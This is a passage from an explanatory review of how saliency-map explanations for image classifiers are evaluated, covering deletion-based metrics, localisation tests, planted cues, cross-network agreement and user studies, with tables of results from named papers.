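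Symmetric Relevance Gain adds the two gains:

(R − average with most important first) + (average with least important first − R).

R cancels, leaving the difference between the two averages, which cannot exceed 1 with any filler. The 40 set-ups then gave just seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups fell to 0.0005, from 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains. Pihlgren and Främling chose the measure for this consistency.

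A consistent test can still favour one kind of map. In their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues used 25 superpixels, few enough to compute Shapley values accurately.

| Method | Symmetric Relevance Gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same filler as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst-matching filler | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one superpixel at a time | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.25 |
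| Keeping one superpixel at a time | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

They conclude that occlusion-based maps are significantly more faithful than pixel-level ones. But the test averages every pixel map over 25 superpixels and then removes whole superpixels, so pixel maps get no credit for fine detail. Even so, LRP narrowly beat removing one superpixel at a time. The clear winner was averaging over many combinations of superpixels, so the result supports that method but not block-based methods in general.

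### Does the map point at the object?

Localisation tests such as the pointing game don't alter the image, so they need no filler. They show only that a map matches people's judgement of where the object is.

Using the background may make a classifier more accurate. A runway, for example, is evidence that a small grey shape is an aeroplane. If the runway contributes most to the score, a faithful map peaks there, and this counts as a miss in the pointing game. A map that always peaks in the centre would do well on ImageNet, where the object is usually in the middle, even though it contains no information about the network. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that the pointing game had almost no correlation with the other tests, and they advise against using it to judge explanations.

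Composite pictures made of several photographs deal with the centre problem and part of the background problem. If one quarter shows an aeroplane on a runway, both count as correct. The test still assumes that the evidence for "aeroplane" lies mostly in that quarter, which may be false if another quarter shows a road or a wide sky. It also doesn't measure detail inside a quarter. WaFR's large lead over the gradient methods on such composites therefore shows that it separates photographs well, but not that it finds the right part of each.

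### Planted cues

Researchers can also test a map against a known answer by adding a mark to the training pictures of one class, training a classifier to rely on it, and checking whether the map highlights the mark. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that high accuracy on such data doesn't guarantee that the network uses the intended feature. Researchers should therefore also remove the mark and check that the classifier's prediction changes.

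The size of the cue then strongly affects which method looks better. Suppose the cue is a square that lines up with a grid of 32-pixel blocks. A perfect block map marks exactly the blocks that contain the cue, while a pixel map marks only a border two pixels wide just inside the cue's edge. The table shows each map's overlap with the cue, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

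| Side of the cue | Block map | Pixel map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 1.6% | 100% |
| 8 pixels | 6.3% | 75% |
| 16 pixels | 25% | 44% |
| 32 pixels | 100% | 23% |
| 64 pixels | 100% | 12% |

Each map behaves the same way in every row, and both find the cue every time. But a benchmark with small marks would favour the pixel map, and one with large marks would favour the block map. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) deliberately uses this effect of mark size. It tests methods that edit a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and its planted cue covers many pixels to expose methods that tend to make small edits.

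*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn birds with removable parts. Redrawing a bird without its beak leaves no hole to fill in the image, and the change in the classifier's output shows how much the beak matters. This is probably the cleanest available measurement of a part's importance. However, it measures the effect of removing a whole region, so it favours methods that estimate the same thing, and a gradient map that correctly describes the effect of tiny changes can score badly.

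### Six networks that judge authenticity

Re Depaolini and Hasson asked whether networks that predict the same human judgments also give the same explanations. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They kept six pretrained networks fixed and trained a small add-on network for each to predict the average rating from its features. They trained every add-on ten times, with different random starting points and different splits of the pictures.

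The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50 to 0.63 on average, depending on the network. The researchers estimate that noise in the ratings limits any model to a correlation of about 0.82. They then compared maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and their own masking method, which used squares of three sizes.

| Method | Correlation between retrained copies | Overlap of the top 5% of pixels, retrained copies | Correlation between different networks |
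|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.41 to 0.81 | Low to moderate |
| LIME | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.39 to 0.52 | Mostly low |
| Multi-scale masking | Not measured | Not measured | Near zero, but 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19 |

The high agreement between copies is less impressive than it looks, because they shared the same underlying features and differed only in the add-on. Grad-CAM's advantage in the last column is also hard to interpret, because its maps are smooth and smooth maps correlate more easily. Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the Grad-CAM maps of all ten copies before comparing networks, but used only one copy of each network for masking because masking was so slow.

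They call the explanations non-identifiable, meaning that a network's success at predicting the ratings doesn't establish which parts of the pictures drove people's judgments. The data support this. If several networks predict the ratings about equally well but their maps highlight different places, the predictions alone give no reason to treat one of the maps as showing how people perceive the pictures.

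Maps that disagree across networks may still be correct, since one network may judge a face by its eyes and another by its skin texture. The study has direct evidence that its networks differ in what they rely on. Authenticity ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with ratings of image quality. Once the researchers removed the part that quality explains, the two VGG networks predicted almost nothing about authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four still predicted a little (0.15 to 0.24). The study also can't show that masking is less reliable than Grad-CAM, because it has no masking results for retrained copies of the same network.

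A smaller result is more relevant to the choice of method. When Re Depaolini and Hasson combined all 60 predictors into one, the correlations between its LIME and masking maps were only about 0.5 to 0.6. Both methods hid regions of the image and were applied to the same model, so the difference must come from the shape and size of the regions, the filler, and how each method turns outputs into scores.

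### Do the maps help people?

A map could score well on every automatic test and still be useless to the person looking at it. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested this by asking 43 people to name the object in photographs masked according to various maps. Some of the maps came from MorphoSHAP, which computes Shapley values for shapes in the picture, such as discs and long strips.

| Method | Correct answers | Chosen as the most interpretable |
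|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT, Shapley values over a tree of regions | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | – |

People liked the shapes far more than Grad-CAM's maps, but their answers were slightly less accurate with the shapes. The task also doesn't test whether people understand the classifier. A mask that leaves a dog's face visible lets anyone answer "dog", even if the network relied on the lead. None of these four maps gives each pixel its own gradient score, so the experiment provides little evidence about blocks versus pixels.

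Baer and colleagues designed a task that people can't solve by recognising the object. They showed 200 participants graphs of artificial measurements over time, with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined a simulated AI's answer. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 more rounds. The highlight overlapped with the stretch that actually determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

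Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. If photographs work similarly, a small lead on a deletion test may make no difference to users. But they may well not, because the highlights in this experiment were continuous stretches on a graph and the AI followed a simple rule.

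Earlier experiments with photographs suggest something similar. Baer and colleagues describe one by Colin and colleagues, in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers from its maps. Their success had no clear link to the maps' automatic scores, and on some datasets people predicted less accurately with the more faithful maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which a control group shown maps unrelated to the classifier predicted its answers less well than people shown no maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps.

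Recent work on finding and correcting a classifier's mistakes mostly combines the two kinds of map. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) pools saliency over named segments, such as the eyes of Chihuahuas, and collects the results for many pictures in a table. This revealed reliance on backgrounds and watermarks, even where accuracy on unfamiliar pictures hardly changed. OSCAR also used pooled maps to correct a hair-colour classifier. These results are good reasons to summarise maps by region when there are thousands of pictures to check, but they are not evidence that a person looking at a single picture learns more from blocks.

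### The reply from defenders of automatic tests

Automatic tests have a strong practical advantage. Pihlgren and Främling compared over 300 pipelines, which would have been impossible with human participants. Experiments with people also have their own bias, because people tend to prefer maps that highlight the object, whether or not the classifier used it.

Defenders can also point out that the tests are more stable than the worst examples suggest. When Vandersmissen and Oramas removed 9 by 9 pixel neighbourhoods instead of single pixels, the rank correlations with the single-pixel results were 0.87 for insertion and 0.89 for deletion. In Blücher and colleagues' comparison, Shapley values still beat every other kind of map when they were computed with a different filler from the one used in the test, so a matching filler can't fully explain their success.

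Better ways to fill in removed pixels may solve part of the problem. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses inpainting, and its metric separates real maps from random ones more clearly than older tests do. When the metric and the older tests ranked maps differently, users overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new metric ranked first. The paper presents this preference as evidence of greater faithfulness as well as plausibility, but it supports only plausibility, because users can't see what the network relied on. The separation from random maps is useful evidence of faithfulness.

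The defence works best for tests that give the same winner when different people run them in different ways. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to the settings can let someone choose the winner in advance, and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead. This wouldn't help if all the settings shared a bias, such as removing large regions. A newer difficulty is that *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a system to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. Its scores on those two tests show that the training worked, but showing that its maps are better explanations would take a test that was not part of the training.
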